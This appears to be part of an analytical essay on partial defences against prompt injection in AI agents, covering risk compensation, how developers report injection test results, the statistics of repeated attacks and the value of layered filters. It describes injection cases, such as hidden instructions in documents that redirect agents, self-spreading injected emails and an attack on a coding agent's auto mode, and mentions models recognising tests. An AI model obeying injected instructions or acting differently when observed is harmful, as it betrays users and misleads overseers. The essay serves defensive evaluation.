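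Schulhoff sells courses, a certification exam, red-teaming (attacking systems for pay to find weaknesses) and security advice, and his essay recommends hiring or training an expert, so he has a reason to criticise a rival product. But he also tells most companies that attacking a model by itself is pointless, which can't help his red-teaming business much.

### Antivirus users who report more trouble

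Researchers have looked for carelessness among users of antivirus software. *The Case against Commercial Antivirus Software* (Jardine, 2020) found that, among 1,072 people surveyed, those with commercial antivirus software were more likely than the others to report a security incident in the past year.

Jardine explains this with a revised form of risk homeostasis theory. In the original theory, developed by the psychologist Gerald Wilde, people adjust their behaviour to maintain a target level of risk. Drivers who put on a seat belt would drive faster until they were in as much danger as before. Risk homeostasis is the extreme form of risk compensation, in which riskier behaviour cancels the whole safety benefit. In Jardine's version, a new security product can make people less safe at first and have little or no effect in the long run.

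His other results fit this pattern. The excess in incidents among antivirus users shrank by about 7 percentage points for each year of use. Non-users who saw certain email habits as riskier reported somewhat fewer incidents, but antivirus users who saw the same risks did not. After five years of use, this difference between the groups had disappeared.

Antivirus users may instead report more incidents because the software makes incidents visible. In the Montreal laptop trial, nearly half of those asked about a missed threat had noticed nothing strange. Suppose 40 in every 100 people encounter malware, whether or not they have antivirus software. If the software alerts users to 38 of those cases, while people without it notice only 20, antivirus users will report almost twice as many incidents despite being equally careful.

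Jardine corrected for this kind of information effect, and also for reverse causation, in which people buy the software after an incident. Antivirus users still reported more incidents. But his figures are self-reported, so they leave out infections that people never noticed. The fading effect could also have an explanation other than carelessness. Someone who bought antivirus software last month because of an infection will report an incident in the past year, while someone who bought it five years ago for the same reason may have nothing recent to report.

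The finding about email is harder to dismiss. If worried people take more care, worry should reduce incidents in both groups, unless the software lets worried people relax. Even so, a survey taken at one time can't show that the software changed anybody's behaviour, and Jardine presents his work as a test of "preliminary plausibility". By contrast, SurfRight found fewer infections on protected machines, using data from scanning computers rather than asking their owners.

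*Risk Compensation in Home-User Computer Security Behavior*, a Carnegie Mellon University study by Pearman, Kumar and colleagues, used data from more than 200 Windows users whom researchers had observed for over a year, and from a survey of 249 people. Antivirus users were more likely than non-users to have switched off system updates, and to say that they delayed or declined updates. Both differences are consistent with risk compensation, but could be due to chance.

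The only clear difference was that antivirus users were more likely to have had a virus in the past, which may be why they bought the software. One participant liked "to poke around on the Internet" and needed something to clean up afterwards. The software may have encouraged this habit, or the participant may have sensibly installed it because they were going to browse that way anyway.

### Seat belts, helmets and vaccines

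The idea that protection makes people careless became famous through an argument about car safety. In 1975 the economist Sam Peltzman argued that safety rules had not reduced road deaths as expected because drivers who felt safer took more risks. A column from ISACA, a professional association for IT auditors and security managers, applies the argument to spam filters, antivirus software and firewalls, but gives no data.

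Later research on seat belts is mixed. Renaud and Warkentin (2017), in *Risk homeostasis in information security*, mention two teams that looked for riskier driving among belt wearers and found none. In another experiment, people who first drove without a belt drove faster after putting one on, but the researchers found no difference between separate groups with and without belts. People may respond to feeling a change in protection rather than to the protection itself.

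If a seat belt halves the chance of dying in a crash, drivers who wear one would have to become careless enough to crash twice as often to lose the whole benefit. Road death rates have instead fallen for decades, although better roads and medical care also contributed.

Public health provides better experiments. In a BMJ analysis, *Is risk compensation threatening public health in the covid-19 pandemic?*, Mantzari, Rubin and Marteau (2020) collected systematic reviews of four kinds of protection said to encourage risk-taking: cycling and skiing helmets, circumcision to prevent HIV, drugs to prevent HIV, and vaccination against HPV, the virus that causes cervical cancer. None of the reviews found good evidence that people took more risks because they were protected. People vaccinated against HPV were, if anything, less likely to have unprotected sex.

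The analysis also covers six randomised trials of face masks in 2,042 households, student residences and pilgrims' tents. Masks did not reduce hand washing in any of the trials, and in two of them the mask groups reported washing their hands more. The analysis concludes that some individuals may compensate, but that the effect is unlikely to cancel a measure's benefit across a population. It also notes that observational studies report compensation more often than experiments do, which is a reason for caution about Jardine's survey.

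Some of this evidence is weaker than it looks. The mask trials were about infections, and none was designed to detect compensation. Some of the HIV drug trials compared the drug with a placebo. If participants didn't know which they were taking, both groups may have felt equally protected, and the comparison would miss any carelessness that feeling caused. The combined rate of bacterial infections was 14 per cent higher with the drug, which could be due to chance or to a modest change in behaviour.

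Complete compensation is therefore rare at most, while partial compensation remains possible and probably depends on the circumstances. James Hedlund, a road safety researcher whose work Renaud and Warkentin discuss, gives four conditions that make it more likely:

- People can tell that the protection is there.
- It affects them personally.
- They have something to gain by taking more risk.
- They are free to change what they do.

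An AI filter on a supplier's servers fails the first condition for most users of the product, who may not know the filter exists. But the manager who bought the product knows about the filter, saves money by giving the agent more work, and decides what the agent can access. By Hedlund's conditions, risk compensation is therefore more likely among managers than among the home users and students whom researchers usually study. The manager may also have less to lose than a cyclist in a helmet, because the victims of a leak may be the company's customers.

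Taking more risk can also be sensible. Renaud and Warkentin describe a study in which people were more willing to use their credit cards online because their banks would refund fraudulent charges. They understood their protection correctly and used it to do something they wanted to do.

### Mistaken belief in AI safeguards

Nobody appears to have compared what companies believe about their AI filters with the results of adaptive tests. The closest experiment, *Are You Sure?* (Li, Dai and colleagues, 2026), is about warnings. The researchers gave 303 people everyday and professional tasks to do with an AI agent, such as choosing the best job candidate from a set of CVs. They set up each agent to mislead its user, in some cases through instructions hidden in a document.

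Li and colleagues randomly assigned participants to one of three warnings. One group saw a notice at the start, another saw a reminder beside every reply, and the third got an alert that interrupted them when the agent produced something suspicious. The share who noticed anything odd was 8.6 per cent with the notice, 20 per cent with the reminder and 25 per cent with the alert.

Stronger warnings therefore helped, but participants who missed the attack despite a reminder or an alert often said that they trusted agents more afterwards. One said that the alert "improved my overall sense of safety". This is a fairly clear case of false confidence, because the safeguard reassured people it had just failed to protect.

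The warnings also helped more people notice something wrong, so these results don't show that they did more harm than good. The study had no group without a warning, and participants' trust may have risen partly because they found the agent useful. The paper gives two different sets of group sizes, so the exact percentages are uncertain.

Participants also overestimated themselves. Before the tasks, about three-quarters felt confident that they could spot problems with AI, but they were no better at noticing attacks than the others. A company that relies on its staff to catch what a filter misses may therefore overestimate both the filter and the staff.

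### Do people check less when software checks for them?

*Safety Nudges* (Elangovan, Wedgwood and colleagues, 2026), a field study, comes closer to measuring added risk. It tested a browser tool that uses a second AI model to check a chatbot's replies for problems such as invented facts and unjustified certainty. For a week, 45 people used their chatbot while the tool ran invisibly. In the second week, they could see its verdict under each reply.

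Participants rated how often they did five things, including checking important information elsewhere and looking at cited sources. All five ratings were lower for the week with visible verdicts, but only one drop was statistically significant. The rating for how often people sought other viewpoints fell from 3.64 to 2.93 on a five-point scale.

Some participants explained how the tool might have this effect. One felt "more comfortable trusting responses that were not flagged", and another said that without the tool "I sometimes don't think to check". Trusting unflagged responses was risky because, in a test on 100 conversations, the tool's judgement of whether there was any problem matched the researchers' own only 75 per cent of the time.

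Other results suggest that people became more careful. Participants rated chatbots as correct less often after using the tool, and 26 of the 45 later said that they were checking replies more than before the study. In the chat logs, they questioned 10.8 per cent of flagged replies when they could see the flag and 8.7 per cent when they could not, though this difference could be due to chance. People may have moved their effort from unflagged replies to flagged ones, which is a good use of time if the flags are accurate.

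The study had no control group that went through a second week without visible verdicts. Participants may have had different things to do that week, or have remembered their ordinary habits as better than they were. The tool checked mainly for a chatbot's own mistakes rather than for attacks, so the study's results apply to prompt injection only by analogy.

The largest study of checking comes from Anthropic, which has a product to promote. *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) concerns a coding agent that used to ask its user before running many commands. In auto mode, software approves or blocks each command instead. Anthropic argued that asking users had become a poor safeguard, since they approved 97 per cent of requests. That figure alone is weak evidence, because most of the requests were probably harmless.

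To test how closely people read requests before approving them, Anthropic hired 1,053 testers through a research company. Partway through a session, the company replaced one request with a clearly dangerous command, though approving it had no effect. The testers stopped 143 of these commands (13.6 per cent), while auto mode stopped 937 of the same commands (89 per cent). The testers' rate fell from about 17 per cent early in a session to about 5 per cent after 50 or more requests.

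Testers caught only six of the dangerous commands that auto mode missed. Together, the two checks would have stopped 943 of the 1,053 commands, just under 90 per cent. A user who stopped reading requests because auto mode was on would have lost less than one percentage point of protection. People who check less because of a safeguard are not necessarily worse off if their own checking wasn't achieving much.

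The testers had no code of their own at stake, so developers working on real projects may read more carefully. Auto mode also encourages people to leave the agent running for hours, which gives it more chances to do something harmful. But on the test's figures, the agent would have to attempt nearly eight times as many dangerous commands for as many to get through as with human approval. A clever attacker might produce commands that auto mode misses far more often than those in the test, and Anthropic still advises users to review high-stakes changes themselves.

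People also become less careful without any new safeguard. The Decoder's *AI agents are thriving in software development but barely exist anywhere else* reports that new users of Claude Code let it work without approval in about 20 per cent of sessions, while users with about 750 sessions do so in over 40 per cent. A company that installed a filter and saw its developers check less over the next year might blame the filter for a change caused by habit.

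People's stated intentions suggest that safeguards could also make them delegate more. *Assistant or Actor?* (2026), a study of 20 students using a general-purpose agent, found that they were very willing to use one in future if it had safeguards. Fifteen wanted better previews of the agent's next actions, and 13 wanted stronger requests for confirmation. Anthropic's figures suggest that people who ask for more confirmation requests may soon stop reading them.

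This evidence shows that people often check AI poorly and that some check less when software does it for them. It doesn't show that the extra risk outweighs the protection. A direct experiment would give developers the same agent with the same filter, tell only half of them that the filter exists, and record how much access each group grants. Renaud and Warkentin explain that such experiments are difficult in security generally because researchers can't expose participants to real harm, and people may behave differently when nothing is at stake. The first problem is easier to solve with agents, because they can work on copies of files and send email that is never delivered.

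### Putting off the redesign

The claim that partial defences delay proper repairs has the least evidence. Renaud and Warkentin mention the worry that a measure adopted because "something must be done" can discourage people from looking for a better one. WhiteHat's figures on web application firewalls are consistent with that worry, but companies may instead have bought firewalls because their repairs were already slow.

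For AI, the evidence is mostly anecdotal. Schulhoff describes a series of reports about prompt injection in Comet, Perplexity's AI browser. Researchers reported a flaw, Perplexity said it had fixed it, and the flaw was still there. Then the same thing happened again. Being able to announce a patch may have made it easier for Perplexity to avoid a deeper change. But Schulhoff's explanation is that the flaw could be fixed only by removing much of what the browser does, and Perplexity had a strong reason to avoid that whether or not it could announce a patch.

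*The Perils of Agency* (2026) describes how 35 developers of AI agents dealt with risks. Fourteen checked the agent's actions or results, in at least one case with a second agent. Nine restricted the data and tools the agent could use, and seven had users confirm or revise what it did. These counts are weak evidence that developers were adding checks instead of limiting access, because some of the agents may have had little access to limit. The developers also used many of their controls to prevent ordinary errors and save computing costs, not to stop attackers.

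Many companies keep dated lists of planned security work. Comparing how long "reduce the agent's permissions" stays on the list at companies with and without a filter would be an easy first step towards finding out whether checks such as filters take the place of limits on what agents can do.

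## What should a report on a partial defence state?

A manager deciding how much access to give an AI agent often has little to go on except the developer's own test results. OpenAI released GPT-6 Sol in September 2026. Cross (2026), in *GPT-6 Sol Scores 97.13% on Indirect Injection Defense*, reports that it scored 99.99 per cent against direct prompt injection, which comes from the user, and 97.13 per cent against indirect injection, which comes from a third party. Cross doesn't explain what OpenAI counted, and without knowing that, a manager can't tell how much protection the scores represent.

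### What 97.13 per cent counts

The scores come from OpenAI's *GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna* (2026), an October update to the models' system card, the document in which a developer publishes a model's safety tests. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), published a month earlier for a more powerful model, describes the test. GPT-Red, a model OpenAI trained to attack its other models, tries to redirect an agent through the material the agent reads. The score is the "defender success rate averaged per defender query". If a query is one attempt on the model, and the October update counted the same way, nearly 3 in 100 indirect attempts and 1 in 10,000 direct attempts succeeded against GPT-6 Sol.

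This doesn't mean that GPT-6 Sol will stop 97 of the next 100 hostile emails a company receives. TechRepublic's *OpenAI’s GPT-5.6 Tests Show Prompt-Injection Gains and Agent Risks* likewise says that an earlier model's percentages described attempts in OpenAI's test environments, not the chance of a real breach. GPT-Red is probably much better at writing injections than the pranksters whose attempts Google found on public web pages, but it may miss something a criminal would think of. The average also depends on which scenarios OpenAI included, because adding easy ones would raise the score without improving the model.

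An average also doesn't show where the failures are. Suppose OpenAI made the same number of attempts in each of 100 scenarios. GPT-6 Sol might have failed about 3 per cent of the time in every scenario, or every time in three scenarios and never in the others. The average would be about the same, but in the second case a company that uses its agent in one of those three scenarios would have no protection.

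The score also leaves out the software around the model. Cross describes flaws that Microsoft disclosed in May 2026 in Semantic Kernel, its software for connecting models to tools. The flaws let an injection run unauthorised code because of how Semantic Kernel handled the model's output, so a better model score would not have fixed them.

### How OpenAI and Anthropic report their tests

OpenAI's card for GPT-6 Astra reports two results for indirect injection that give very different impressions. In the company's own test with GPT-Red, Astra resisted 99.79 per cent of attempts. Gray Swan, a company that tests AI systems, ran 1,810 selected attacks and estimated that an attacker with 15 attempts would succeed in 8.5 per cent of cases, compared with 27.0 per cent for the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol. Gray Swan took these attacks from contests held no later than April 2026, months before Astra came out,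 so this was in effect a static test, and an attacker who could study Astra might do better.

OpenAI reports jailbreak results by attack budget. Its attackers adapt over several turns, and the model passes at a budget of n attempts only if it gives no unsafe help in any of them. OpenAI runs these tests without the filters that protect the finished product, so the results probably understate how hard the product is to jailbreak. The Gray Swan test used a version of Astra with safeguards enabled, which a reader would need to know to compare the two sets of results.

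Anthropic has given more detail on prompt injection in at least one card. According to the technology news site VentureBeat, the card for Claude Opus 4.6, released in February 2026, separated results by type of task, number of attempts and whether safeguards were on. In a coding environment, all 200 attempts failed even without safeguards. When the model operated a computer through its screen, with extended reasoning on, a single attempt succeeded 17.8 per cent of the time without safeguards. By the 200th attempt, the figure was 78.6 per cent without safeguards and 57.1 per cent with them. A buyer can see from these results that the safeguards helped but weren't enough for an agent that faces a persistent attacker. Anthropic has also used separate headings in a card for outside testing, adaptive attackers and a live bug bounty (a scheme that pays people who find flaws).

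Gray Swan's test gives buyers some basis for comparing the two companies. The Decoder's *Opus 5 may have solved browser-based prompt injection* reports an attack success rate of 2.0 per cent after 15 attempts for Claude Opus 5, down from 5.5 per cent for Opus 4.8. That is lower than Astra's 8.5 per cent, but the figures are comparable only if Gray Swan used the same attacks and the same kinds of safeguards for both companies.

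### From one attempt to many

If a single attempt succeeds with probability p, it fails with probability 1 − p. If attempts are independent, the chance that all k of them fail is (1 − p) multiplied by itself k times. The chance of at least one success is therefore

1 − (1 − p)^k.

The table applies the formula to a rate of 1 per cent per attempt and to three of OpenAI's scores.

| Success rate per attempt | 10 attempts | 100 attempts | 1,000 attempts |
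|---|---|---|---|
| 2.87% (GPT-6 Sol, indirect) | 25% | 95% | almost 100% |
| 1% | 10% | 63% | almost 100% |
| 0.21% (GPT-6 Astra, indirect) | 2% | 19% | 88% |
| 0.01% (GPT-6 Sol, direct) | 0.1% | 1% | 10% |

Real attempts aren't independent, however, so the formula can be far off. For Opus 4.6, at 17.8 per cent per attempt, it gives an 86 per cent chance of success after ten attempts and near certainty well before 200, but Anthropic measured 78.6 per cent at 200. This is probably because some scenarios were easy to attack and others very hard. Suppose attempts succeed 2 per cent of the time in one scenario and never in another, for an average of 1 per cent. After 100 attempts on each, the attacker has an 87 per cent chance of success in the first and none in the second, which averages 43 per cent. The formula gives 63 per cent for the average rate. Variation between scenarios always lowers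 the true figure in this way.

Learning has the opposite effect, because an attacker who revises each attempt after seeing the last one should get better. One defence that Deep and colleagues tested lasted well over 200 rounds before it failed badly. A low success rate over the first hundred attempts is therefore weak evidence of the rate over the next hundred.

Successful attacks can also come in clusters. An attacker who finds a method that works on one company's agent can try it on every other company's agents that use the same model. Cross reports that OpenAI's testers, in simulated environments, found injections that made an agent copy the attack into its own emails and files, where other agents could pick it up. A company with a thousand agents might therefore see no successful attacks for months and then many in a day.

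A developer should therefore publish the success rates measured after 1, 10 and 100 attempts, so that readers don't have to calculate them from a single average. The two tests of OpenAI's models show that this calculation is unreliable. Applied to the GPT-Red scores, the formula gives success rates after 15 attempts of 44 per cent against GPT-5.6 Sol and 3 per cent against Astra. Gray Swan estimated 27.0 and 8.5 per cent.

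A share of test cases isn't a rate per attempt either. Gray Swan's 8.5 per cent already allows for 15 attempts, so using it as p in the formula would count the repeated attempts twice.

### When every attack fails

In Claude Opus 5's best result, no attack on its browser agent succeeded in 129 test scenarios, according to The Decoder's report on Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for the model. The true failure rate could still be above zero, and statisticians have a quick way to estimate how high it could be.

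If the true success rate is p, the chance of seeing no success in n independent tests is (1 − p)^n. The largest rate that remains plausible, at the usual 95 per cent confidence level, is the one that would produce a clean record only 5 per cent of the time:

(1 − p)^n = 0.05.

Taking logarithms gives n × ln(1 − p) = ln 0.05, or about −3. For small p, ln(1 − p) is about −p, so p is about 3/n. Statisticians call this the rule of three. No success in 300 tests means the true rate is probably below 1 per cent. For 129 scenarios, the bound is about 2.3 per cent. That is not enough evidence for The Decoder's headline that Opus 5 "may have solved" the problem for browsers.

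The bound applies only to attacks like the ones in the test. Simon Willison, a programmer who writes about AI, describes a public challenge in which people emailed an assistant running on Opus 4.6 to try to make it leak a secret. Nobody managed it in 6,000 attempts, which by the rule of three puts the success rate below 0.05 per cent. But when the same model operated a computer through its screen, 17.8 per cent of single attempts succeeded. Many of the emails may also have repeated the same few ideas, so there may have been far fewer than 6,000 independent tests. Willison was impressed, but still wouldn't recommend using such a system where an injection could do irreversible damage.

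### A model disclosure

A useful report should start by naming the type of attack covered, the outcome that counts as a success and the exact version of the product, including which safeguards were on. The model's name may not be enough. For example, Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1 describes one model that the company releases in two forms with different levels of safeguards.

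The reported attack budget should include attempts, hours, money and computing power. OpenAI estimates that one part of its automated search for jailbreaks in Astra used the equivalent of 200,000 hours on an A100 AI processor, counting only the computation needed to run Astra itself. Finding nothing in a search that size is far stronger evidence for a defence than finding nothing in an afternoon.

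A report should also state what the testers knew about the defence. OpenAI's own testers could read Astra's reasoning and the company's internal safeguard policies. Four outside firms could see which stage of the defence had blocked each attempt. None of the four found a jailbreak that met OpenAI's criteria for severity, but OpenAI's own search found new jailbreaks that gave help with hacking, and the company then added defences against them. A reader told only about the four firms would overestimate the defence.

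A report on a partial defence should give attack success rates by number of attempts, the number of scenarios tested, and results for the worst scenario as well as the average. It should also report static and adaptive attacks separately. OpenAI's static jailbreak test shows why this separation matters. GPT-5.6 Sol refused only 5.8 per cent of the test's high-risk biology prompts, while Astra refused 97.3 per cent. OpenAI explains that attacking models wrote the prompts specifically to beat earlier GPT models. GPT-5.6 Sol's score is therefore much worse than its behaviour in ordinary use, and the comparison probably exaggerates how much Astra improved. OpenAI reduced one source of bias by taking half of the prompts from an attacker it had not used in training.

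A report should give a defence's false positive rate alongside its success rate. SecureBio, a biosecurity organisation, found that Astra with safeguards refused 82.9 per cent of the requests it should refuse, compared with 66.2 per cent for GPT-5.6 Sol. Astra also refused 4.7 per cent of harmless requests, up from 1 per cent. A biology laboratory choosing between the two models would want both figures.

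A report should list the defence's known gaps, even if the marketing department objects, because customers can act on them more easily than on anything else in the report. For example, OpenAI discloses that its monitor for agents that exceed their instructions does not cover Astra in the Chat Completions API, one of the channels other companies' software can use to reach its models. A customer who needs the monitor can choose another channel.

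Developers change models so often that every score needs a date. OpenAI's *Deployment safety* page lists a card for GPT-6 Astra on 3 September, the *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026) on 17 November, and several smaller updates in between. Newer versions aren't always stronger. Mowshowitz (2026), in *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, notes that OpenAI saw jailbreak resistance get worse in testing and adjusted the boundary at which the new models refuse high-risk requests. The company's cards also carry change logs, and one entry for Astra corrects health scores that were wrong because of a misconfigured test.

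Finally, the report should state how many successful attacks the developer knows of since the test, how they harmed the victims, and what the developer changed afterwards. It should also describe how the developer looks for such attacks.

### Rewriting a vague claim

OpenAI describes Astra as "significantly more robust to prompt injections than GPT-5.6 Sol". The company's evidence supports the claim, but a manager can't use it to decide whether an agent should have access to the payments system. The table shows the claim rewritten as a disclosure, with figures from the card.

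| Item | Disclosure for GPT-6 Astra |
|---|---|
| Threat covered | Instructions in outside content that redirect an agent towards harmful actions, such as stealing data or making payments. Safeguards enabled. |
| Attack budget | 1,810 selected attacks, with up to 15 attempts per scenario |
| Testers' knowledge | The attacks predate Astra, so nobody had adapted them to it |
| Success by number of attempts | 8.5% of cases within 15 attempts (GPT-5.6 Sol: 27.0%) |
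| False positives | To be added: harmless tasks that the agent wrongly refuses or abandons |
| Known gaps | No result in this test for attackers who study Astra. Other gaps to be added. |
| Test date | Card published 3 September 2026; newer version released in November |
| Incidents since | To be added |

OpenAI's prompt injection results don't fill in the missing entries. An honest disclosure would leave those entries blank until OpenAI had the figures. The GPT-Red result could go in a second column, because it is measured in a different unit and involves a different kind of attacker.

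Few customers will read a table like this, so the sales page needs a version in plain words. It might read: "In an outside test published in September 2026, attackers who had 15 attempts hijacked Astra in 8.5 per cent of cases, down from 27.0 per cent for GPT-5.6 Sol. Attackers who study Astra may do better. Don't rely on it alone for actions you can't undo." This is still good publicity, since the rate fell by more than two-thirds. It would also put the company in a stronger position if a regulator challenged its advertising as misleading.

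### Does disclosure help attackers?

A report of this kind contains rates and outcomes, which an attacker can't use as an attack. Developers already know how to separate such results from details that would help attackers. OpenAI keeps a fuller internal report on Astra's safeguards that includes information attackers could use, and it showed its detailed biological attack scenarios to selected outsiders without publishing them. To help people understand the risk, it published its example of the agent that sent a user's resignation, having already used the attack to strengthen the agent. Large customers could get more detail than the public under a confidentiality agreement.

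Some disclosures do help attackers. Anyone who read that Opus 4.6 withstood every attack on coding but often failed when operating a computer knew which kind of agent to target. But an attacker could have found this out by testing. At 17.8 per cent per attempt, the formula gives about a 75 per cent chance of success within seven attempts. A small company would have had to hire testers or learn of the weakness from an incident. Keeping it secret would have delayed attackers by a few minutes and left customers unaware of it.

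Keeping a defence's design secret adds a little protection. In the retest by Nasr and colleagues, an automated search usually beat one defence without knowing anything about it, but did better with full knowledge of the design. That is a reason to leave the design out of a public report, but a customer should not count on the design staying secret.

The hardest flaw to report is a specific one that still works. In software security, the details usually stay private until a repair is ready. Prompt injection has no complete repair, so a developer who followed that rule strictly could stay silent forever. It would be better to set a publication date when somebody reports the flaw, and to tell customers at once which feature it affects so that they can switch it off. Report URI switched off file uploads in this way while it waited for the PHP repair.

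### Will developers train for the test?

Published scores give developers a reason to improve the score instead of the defence. OpenAI uses GPT-Red's attacks both to train its production models and to measure their resistance to injection, so the training and the test overlap. Between GPT-5.6 Sol and Astra, the failure rate in this test fell from 3.77 to 0.21 per cent, a factor of 18. In Gray Swan's test it fell by a factor of about three, or three and a half after converting both figures to single attempts with the formula. Astra may have learned to resist GPT-Red's kinds of attack better than attacks in general. Gray Swan's selected attacks may also be harder. In either case, the smaller improvement is safer to plan around, and it is still large.

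Developers can also raise their scores by choosing what to count. The same model scores 99.79 per cent if the developer counts attempts resisted and 91.5 per cent if an outside tester counts cases that survive 15 attempts. A standard form removes that choice. Reporting false positives also makes it harder to present a model as robust when it refuses nearly everything. OpenAI acknowledges that some of GPT-6 Luna's higher jailbreak scores may reflect a tendency to refuse more requests, including legitimate ones.

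Tests also become less useful as models improve. OpenAI has dropped two older prompt injection tests because recent models score so well that the results no longer distinguish between them. Testers need new attacks, but they should also keep rerunning a sample of the old ones, since the GPT-6.2 results show that resistance can decline. Models may also recognise that they are being tested. Mowshowitz reports that OpenAI found more signs of this in GPT-6.2 Astra than in GPT-6 Astra. A model that recognises a planted email as a test might resist it and still obey a real attack, although the finding wasn't specifically about injection.

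The best protection against all of this is a test the developer has never seen. A company with an agent that issues refunds could write 300 varied attacks and run them on a copy of the agent, using the company's own emails, tools and permissions. If all 300 failed, the success rate for attacks like those would probably be below 1 per cent, and the developer could not have trained the model to pass the test.

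## How much is a partial defence worth to a deployer?

A company that has measured how often attacks on its agent succeed still has to work out how much damage the successful ones will do. That depends on what the agent can do as well as on the filter, so giving the agent more power can cancel out the entire benefit of a good filter.

### From success rates to money

The expected loss from attacks over a year is

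attempts × success rate × loss per success.

Suppose a company's agent reads outside documents, 10,000 of which contain hostile instructions each year. Without a defence, 20 per cent of these attacks succeed, and each success costs $500. The expected loss is 10,000 × 0.20 × $500, or $1 million a year. If a filter cuts the success rate to 1 per cent, the expected loss falls to $50,000. The filter is worth $950,000 a year, minus its price and the cost of dealing with harmless documents it blocks.

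Encouraged by this, the company lets the agent make payments, and a successful attack now costs $20,000. The expected loss becomes 10,000 × 0.01 × $20,000, or $2 million, twice what it was before the filter.

The filter still works as well as before. Without it, an agent that could make payments would lose $40 million a year. Allowing payments added $1.95 million to the expected loss, which could still be sensible if automatic payments save more than that in staff time. The manager had false confidence if they assumed the filter had made payments safe and never did the calculation. The calculation should also include customers' losses, which a company might otherwise ignore.

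To find how far a company can go before it is worse off than it was without the filter, write N for attempts, p for the success rate and L for the loss per success, with 0 for the original agent and 1 for the agent with a filter and new powers. The company still loses less than before if

N₁ × p₁ × L₁ < N₀ × p₀ × L₀,

which rearranges to

(N₁ / N₀) × (L₁ / L₀) < p₀ / p₁.

In the example, p₀ / p₁ is 20, so the twentyfold cut in the success rate is cancelled if the product of exposure and loss per success rises twentyfold. The payments raised the loss per success fortyfold, so the total doubled. Giving the agent access to five times as many hostile documents and raising the loss per success fourfold would also have cancelled the whole benefit. Attempts may also rise without any decision by the company, because payments attract attackers.

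Underestimating p₁ is expensive. Suppose a static test put p₁ at 1 per cent, but adaptive attackers succeed 10 per cent of the time. A manager who increases exposure times loss tenfold expects to lose $500,000 a year, half the undefended figure, but the company actually loses $5 million.

Vendors often state the share of attacks a filter catches, which is not the same as p₁. A filter that catches 95 per cent of attacks would cut a 20 per cent success rate to 1 per cent only if the attacks it misses are as likely to work as the ones it catches. *Confidently Wrong* (2026) supports that assumption for two widely used detectors. Of the attacks they missed, 39 to 44 per cent succeeded against the model, and 37 to 46 per cent of the ones they caught would have succeeded. Those detectors were much weaker than the filter in the example, and missed more than half of the attacks that worked.

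A deployer needs to estimate the loss per successful attack separately for each job. In the simulated scams in *Toward Safety-Aware AI Agents in Realistic Social Engineering Attack Scenarios* (2026), attacks succeeded least often in workplace tasks, at 31.7 per cent, but each success there caused a larger loss than in any other area except payments. A deployer who ranked agents by attack success rate alone would have judged the workplace agent the safest.

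### Is 99 per cent a failing grade?

Simon Willison would object to crediting the filter with $950,000. Guardrail vendors often claim to catch 95 per cent of attacks, but Willison (2025) replies in *The lethal trifecta for AI agents* that this is "very much a failing grade" in web application security. He says the same of 99 per cent, because an attacker's job is to find the 1 per cent that gets through.

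Willison (2025) disputes the common argument that no security fix works every time, giving the example of parameterised queries. If a programmer makes a mistake in using them, somebody can report it, and once it is fixed the protection is complete again. He also rejects a suggestion in *The Economist* that AI engineers should learn from the Victorians, who overbuilt their bridges because they couldn't trust the iron. He points out that attackers, unlike poor iron, will look for a system's weakness.

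He is right about a persistent attacker who needs only one success. Suppose an attacker can make 500 independent attempts to get a company's merger plans, and a leak would cost the company $5 million. If each attempt has a 20 per cent chance of working, the attacker is practically certain to succeed. If the chance is 1 per cent, the repeated-attempt formula still gives a 99.3 per cent chance of at least one success. Cutting the success rate per attempt twentyfold therefore reduces the expected loss by about $33,000, or less than 1 per cent.

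His argument also holds when the company could not survive a single successful attack. A 1 per cent chance of losing $50 million in a year has the same expected loss as a thousand certain losses of $500. A company with $10 million in the bank could cover the small losses, but the large one would bankrupt it. The company therefore has to consider its worst single loss as well as its expected loss.

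The argument fails for the 10,000 hostile documents if they come from many people who each try once or twice. No single miss matters much, and each year the filter prevents 1,900 losses of $500. A defence can also deter attackers by raising their costs. Training described in *SecPO* (2026) raised the average cost of a successful attack from $5.92 to $34.90, which would deter an attacker who expects to make $20 but not one who expects to make $20,000.

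Prompt injection has no complete fix, which the comparison with SQL injection assumes. A company that turns down a 99 per cent filter can't buy a 100 per cent one instead. It can go without a filter, give the agent less power, or not use an agent. Willison mostly recommends giving the agent less power, but he doesn't dismiss every partial defence. When Anthropic made auto mode the default in its coding agent, he accepted that it was better than constantly asking people for approval, but pointed out that it still missed 11 per cent of the dangerous commands in Anthropic's test.

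Anthropic had reported that none of 720 prompt injection attempts by an outside testing company succeeded against three of its models in auto mode. The testers had developed the attacks against an older model, so this was close to a static test. Willison asked for more independent confirmation, and later events support his case. Willison (2026) reports in *Breaking Claude Code Opus 5 Auto Mode* that within three weeks the security researcher Johann Rehberger had found an attack that ran malicious code on the user's computer and, Rehberger said, worked 80 per cent of the time. Willison later agreed with a reader that this wasn't a classic prompt injection, because the model had not followed instructions from a website. The result therefore doesn't contradict Anthropic's, but the harm to the computer's owner would be the same.

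### Adding a second layer

A company that finds one filter too weak may add another. If each misses 10 per cent of attacks and they fail independently, only 1 per cent of attacks will get past both. If they miss exactly the same attacks, the second filter adds nothing and 10 per cent still get through.

Alotaibi and Ahmed (2026), in *How Diverse Are Layered Safeguards?*, give the formula for the cases in between. If the two layers miss shares p₁ and p₂ of the same attacks, the share that gets past both is

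p₁p₂ + ρ√(p₁(1 − p₁)p₂(1 − p₂)),

where ρ is the correlation between their failures. For two filters that each miss 10 per cent, this comes to 0.01 + 0.09ρ. With no correlation the result is 1 per cent, with perfect correlation it is 10 per cent, and with a correlation of 0.43 it is 4.9 per cent.

The middle figure is realistic for two AI models checking the same thing. In *Evaluate the Stack, Not the Layer*, Yang (2026) tested ways of blocking dangerous actions by agents, such as deleting a production database. The checks included four language models acting as judges and 174 rules that matched patterns in the text of each action. The tests included 560 actions that a check should have blocked.

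| Layers | Missed by each alone | Missed by both if independent | Actually missed by both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two AI judges | 10.5% and 10.5% | 1.1% | 5.2% |
| Rules and one AI judge | 13.4% and 10.5% | 1.4% | 1.3% |

A company that used two judges and estimated its losses by multiplying their miss rates would get a figure nearly five times too low. On their own, the rules did slightly worse than a judge, but pairing a judge with the rules worked much better than pairing it with a second judge. Improving a layer can also be a waste of money. An extra set of rules for cloud services cut the rules' own miss rate by a fifth, but caught nothing that any group of three judges had missed.

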